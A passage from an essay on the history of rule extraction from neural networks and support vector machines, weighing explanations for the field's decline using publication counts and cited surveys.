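The counts are incomplete. El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted only new methods for extracting rules from feedforward networks, and excluded rules in fuzzy logic. They took some of their papers from seven earlier surveys, three of which date from 1995 to 1998, so they may have found work from the 1990s more easily than later work. Their list omits *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), which prunes a network with one hidden layer and then extracts rules from the grouped values of its hidden units. Including it would raise the count for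 2010–14 from three to four.

### Where the work continued

In 1996 rule extraction had two workshops of its own, the one in Brighton where Golea presented his theorem and another at NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks. By 2000, some of the same researchers were presenting their work at a workshop on neural-symbolic integration, the wider research programme of combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, by Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, describes this programme as a cycle in which one builds existing knowledge into a network, trains the network and, as the last step, extracts the improved knowledge.

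Other researchers extracted simple automata from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Zhou reports that Tickle and colleagues added a category for programs that do this to the standard classification in 1998. None of this work appears in the table.

Applications also continued. *Quo Vadis?* (Diederich, Tickle and Geva, 2010) cites a 2003 *Management Science* article by Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, who used extracted rules and decision tables to evaluate credit risk. El Mekkaoui and colleagues don't list the 2003 article.

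Researchers also began to extract rules from support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin and became popular around 2000. Their output depends on a weighted comparison with selected training examples, which is no easier to read than a network's weights. Núñez and colleagues published a method in 2002, three more papers followed in 2005, and Joachim Diederich edited a book on the subject in 2008. Diederich had co-written the 1995 survey that set out the standard classification of methods, so at least one leading researcher went on to work on rule extraction for the new models.

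Work on rule extraction had spread widely, judging by a bibliometric page from the Swedish university KTH. KTH sorts publications into clusters of related research, and its rule extraction cluster has 484 of them, several times the number in the 2023 review. Only 36% of the papers that use "rule extraction" as a keyword are in this cluster, and the rest are in others. Papers in the cluster appeared in journals of operations research, medical informatics and neural networks.

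The decline, then, was in new methods for ordinary feedforward networks. This is different from a lack of influence, which some researchers were already complaining about in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had not made as much of an impact as it should have. Most of the decline shown in the table came later.

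Craven and Shavlik argued that the field could still have a significant impact if researchers turned to "several commonly overlooked issues", then described how their own work addressed them. Much of the testimony from the period also presents a problem alongside the author's own solution. Authors have a reason to emphasize the problems their work addresses, so these statements are better evidence of what researchers found difficult than of why others lost interest.

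### Intractable searches

If exponential search caused the decline, methods that work through each unit's inputs should have declined most, while polynomial-time black-box methods should have declined little. The documents should also show researchers complaining about running time.

The counts partly fit this account. Papers of the subset type fell from ten in 1990–94 to five, two and then none in the next three five-year periods. The total stayed nearly steady during the first drop because other network methods, many of which pruned the network first, were taking their place. The net decline between 1995–99 and 2005–09 was entirely in papers with a decompositional method, which fell from 13 to three while the others rose from five to six.

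These numbers are small, though, and one group has a large effect on them. Setiono, who helped to develop NeuroRule, co-wrote six of the 13 decompositional papers from 1995–99. Many of the methods that disappeared also avoided a full exponential search by pruning connections, grouping weights or learning a small tree for each unit. Researchers may have given up on them for other reasons, such as the objection that trained networks spread a concept across many units.

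The prediction about black-box methods fits the publication counts less well. By 1996, Craven and Shavlik had published Trepan, which extracts a decision tree from any classifier in polynomial time. If speed had been the main obstacle, such methods should have taken over. But the number of papers with a black-box, or "pedagogical", method was three in 1990–1994, three in 1995–1999, four in 2000–2004, none in 2005–2009 and two in 2010–2014.

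But a count of papers can't show whether a problem was abandoned or solved. A black-box method that works on one classifier works on others too, so researchers don't need a new one for each. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, calls black-box extraction from these models "trivial", particularly when the data have few features. It only requires running a program that learns trees or rules on the machine's answers, which leaves little to publish.

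Diederich also reports that most studies of support vector machines at the time used a decompositional approach. If the complexity of analyzing networks from the inside had driven researchers away, they probably would not have tried the same approach on the next popular model. However, the algorithms were different, and Diederich says that nobody had yet studied their complexity systematically.

Golea's theorem gave researchers no clear reason to leave either, since learning rules directly from data is often NP-hard too.

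Among the authors of this period, Holena is the most explicit about computing cost. He was extracting formulas of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. All the existing methods of this kind needed a special network built for the purpose. Holena asked whether one could extract such formulas from an ordinary network, and gave an algorithm for the case of one hidden layer:

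1. Replace the curve of each hidden unit with a chain of m straight pieces.
2. Divide the input space into regions in which every hidden unit stays on one piece. With h hidden units, there can be as many as m^h regions.
3. Cut the regions into simpler shapes, refine these, and build a logical formula for each part.
4. Combine the parts into one formula.

Ten pieces and ten hidden units allow up to ten billion regions. The complexity of constructing the formulas grows even faster. It is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 quintillion when n is 6. Holena called the complexity "unacceptably high" and presented the algorithm only as a proof that extraction is possible in principle.

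His verdict applies only to that algorithm, not to rule extraction as a whole. In the same article he describes a method based on a special network, which he and others had already used successfully in several practical applications. Most methods from the 1990s produced ordinary true-or-false rules and did not have this computational burden.

Lehmann and colleagues also identified their algorithm's running time, which is exponential in the number of inputs, as its bottleneck. They expected practical methods to depart from exact extraction and did not claim that their own results would be directly useful in practice.

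In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik observed that people seldom used neural networks for data mining because the models were often incomprehensible and took too long to train. This complaint about time concerns training rather than rule extraction. Slow training makes a network less attractive, however quickly someone can extract rules from it afterwards.

### Rules that explained little

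Unreadable output should have discouraged users even where extraction was fast. It should also have led researchers to work on shortening rule sets, and they should have met the same problem when they moved to other models.

Lehmann and colleagues criticize the obvious method of trying every input and writing one rule for each input that switches an output on. They say the resulting set of rules is usually highly redundant and typically as hard to understand as the network itself.

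Lehmann and colleagues' remedy works for outputs that never switch off when another feature comes on. It goes through the inputs in order of how many features are on, starting with the fewest, and adds a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. Suppose an output is on when p is on, or when q and r are both on. Five of the eight possible inputs switch it on, so the obvious method writes five rules. The ordered method writes only "if p" and "if q and r", because these two rules also cover the other three inputs. Lehmann and colleagues proved that this gives the shortest possible set of rules, and that there is only one such set.

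When rules can include negated conditions, the shortest exact set of rules is not always unique. Take an output that is on whenever p, q and r are not all equal. Three rules describe it exactly: "p and not q", "q and not r", and "r and not p". So do "p and not r", "r and not q", and "q and not p". Both sets are as short as possible, and they have no rule in common. Two people could extract perfect rules from the same network and explain how it works differently, so even a short exact list is not the only explanation of a network.

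Diederich makes a similar complaint about length. He compares large rule sets from neural networks with the traces expert systems printed to justify their conclusions, which could contain hundreds of conditions. He concludes that such rule sets "offer limited or no explanation capability". But one of his experiments suggests that short rules can fail too.

Diederich and his co-workers trained support vector machines on business news articles from the Persian Gulf, using the frequencies of up to 6,484 word stems in each article but not their order. They trained one machine to identify the author, and a decision-tree program reduced its behaviour to seven rules with 17 conditions in total. This is an excellent result by the usual measures, but the conditions were based on the frequency of stems such as "percent", "product" and "compani", and Diederich could not tell whether they reflected the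 author's style or favourite subjects.

Another machine had to recognize emotional content, and its cross-validation error was 8.6%. The extracted rules were again short, and none referred to an emotion. They relied on stems such as "estat", which came almost entirely from the phrase "real estate" in articles about the building boom in Dubai. Diederich suspected that the machine was partly recognizing topics. If so, the rules had revealed something useful, and he says one could count the extraction as a success.

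There are other possible explanations. The tree program could handle only the 200 most frequent stems, so it may have missed what the machine had learned from the rest. The emotion labels came from an automatic clustering of words and had names like "boom" and "demand", so they may have been closer to topics than emotions from the start. The rules were also unreliable. Only eight of the 120 articles used for extraction were positive examples, and in cross-validation the tree program was wrong on 13.3% of the articles, compared with 6.7% for always answering "other emotion".

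Because people may not understand a rule set even when it has few rules and conditions, Diederich proposed "semantic comprehensibility" as a further criterion, but he gave no way to measure it.

This is good evidence that rule sets often disappointed the people who extracted them, but it explains less well why the decline came when it did. Towell and Shavlik reported sets of more than 300 rules in 1993, near the start of the busiest period, and for several years researchers responded to such long lists by looking for better methods.

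### The turn to support vector machines

If rule extraction declined simply because neural networks went out of fashion, we would expect papers on all kinds of network extraction to have declined together, regardless of the methods' running times. We would also expect researchers to have applied extraction to the models that replaced neural networks, and interest in extraction to have returned when neural networks became popular again.

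The evidence supports the second and third predictions well. Work on support vector machines began in 2002 and took its aims, its classification of methods and some of its people directly from the earlier field. The number of papers in the table then rose from three in 2010–14 to 17 in 2015–19, as deep learning became popular. Exact extraction was as hard in 2018 as it had been in 2008, so a fixed computational limit cannot explain the rise.

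The rise doesn't prove that fashion caused the earlier fall, because deep networks brought new applications and new worries about opaque decisions, and either could have revived a field that had declined for some other reason. The type of work also changed when interest returned. Of the 18 papers from 1995–99, 13 have a decompositional method, but only one of the 17 from 2015–19 does, although four of the five from 2020–21 do again.

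The first prediction fits the early part of the decline poorly. Through 2009, the number of papers without a decompositional method stayed at five or six per period, while the number with one fell. Both groups shrank only in 2010–14.

Toth and Abrahart (2011), in *More than just a passing fad*, tracked publications that used neural networks to model and forecast river flow, and described growth up to 2010. "Reduced interest in neural networks" is therefore, at most, true of some communities, such as machine learning, and may not describe the people using them in engineering and science.

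Ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, were another competitor, and researchers extracted rules from them too. Zhou and colleagues published a method for ensembles of neural networks in 2003. Diederich describes a student project in which a support vector machine combined the predictions of several programs to forecast the next day's return on US shares. The extracted rule was that the combination predicts −1 if the tree program C4.5 predicts −1, and +1 otherwise, which is very short but only refers the reader to another model.

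### Trees learned directly from the data

Someone who wants a readable classifier doesn't need a neural network. Programs such as C4.5 learn trees and rules directly from the data, and in 1990s experiments they were sometimes as accurate as the networks. If these programs drew users away from rule extraction, we would expect extraction to have survived mainly where networks were clearly more accurate, and researchers to have worried about how to identify those cases.

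At the end of the 1990s, after ten years of research, researchers were still looking for criteria for when extracting rules from a neural network would work better than learning a decision tree. Users had little way to choose between the two except to try both.

Zhou concluded that if a network is no more accurate than the alternatives on a problem, one should use an alternative. On this view, rule extraction is worthwhile only on problems where networks are more accurate, and only if the rules keep enough of that advantage.

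Löfström and Johansson, in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, report that many studies found extracted models more accurate than transparent models learned directly from the same data. One reason may be that a network can smooth out errors in the training labels and label as many extra cases as the tree-learning program needs. But people who design extraction methods tend to test them on problems where networks do well, as Craven did deliberately, so these studies probably overstate how often an ordinary user would benefit. Löfström and Johansson try to predict the gain for each data set rather than assume it.

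Demand for readable rules continued. In 2005, Holena described extracting logical rules as the mainstream of data mining, with neural networks as one of several sources of rules. Van Belle and Lisboa (2013), in *Research directions in interpretable machine learning models*, still blamed opaque models for the gap between advances in machine learning theory and their practical impact. People could get rules without a network, so the evidence fits competition from tree and rule learners better than it fits a general loss of interest in explanation.

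The timing of the decline is also hard to explain by competition from decision trees, which were older than Quinlan's 1993 book on C4.5 and available throughout the boom. Competition could still have had a slow effect, because researchers can go on proposing methods for years before it becomes clear that few people are using them. Craven and Shavlik's 1997 remark about data miners suggests that few were.

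### No agreed way to choose a method

The record looks much like what we would expect from poor evaluation, with many methods, no accepted winner and little software. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed nearly as many distinct methods as papers. Diederich, Tickle and Geva wrote that after two decades of research, rule extraction was generally not part of data mining tools, and that a significant commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. The obstacles they listed included a lack of evaluation techniques in experiments and a lack of larger benchmark data sets. They did not single out computing time as an obstacle.

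Two years earlier Diederich had sounded more satisfied, writing that work on neural networks had "undoubtedly" produced techniques suitable for data mining and commercial applications. He presented it as a model for work on support vector machines. Both judgements can be true, since a suitable technique can still go unused, but they show how much an assessment can depend on what its author is arguing for.

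Methods were hard to rank partly because of the conflict Zhou described between fidelity and accuracy. If a network makes ten mistakes in 100 test cases, a set of rules that matches its output in every case has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Changing the rules to correct five of those mistakes raises their accuracy to 95% but lowers their fidelity to 95%.

The standard 1995 framework required both fidelity to the network and accuracy, but gave no guidance on which to prefer when they conflicted. In Zhou's own work, a program gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another. Other researchers presented fidelity at or near 100% as a success, while several reported with equal satisfaction that their rules were more accurate than the network.

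Support vector machines are most useful for data with many features, such as text and images, but Diederich found that most extraction studies used benchmarks with only a few. He thought this made the results "not very meaningful". A program that takes exponential time can also look practical on a data set with nine features, so it is hard to separate weak evaluation from intractability here.

Weak evaluation explains the lack of adoption better than it explains the later fall in papers. Evaluation had been weak from the beginning, yet researchers published 38 papers on new methods in the 1990s. A company choosing a method in 2005 would have found dozens, most tested by their own designers on different data, and the software it already had usually would not have included any of them.
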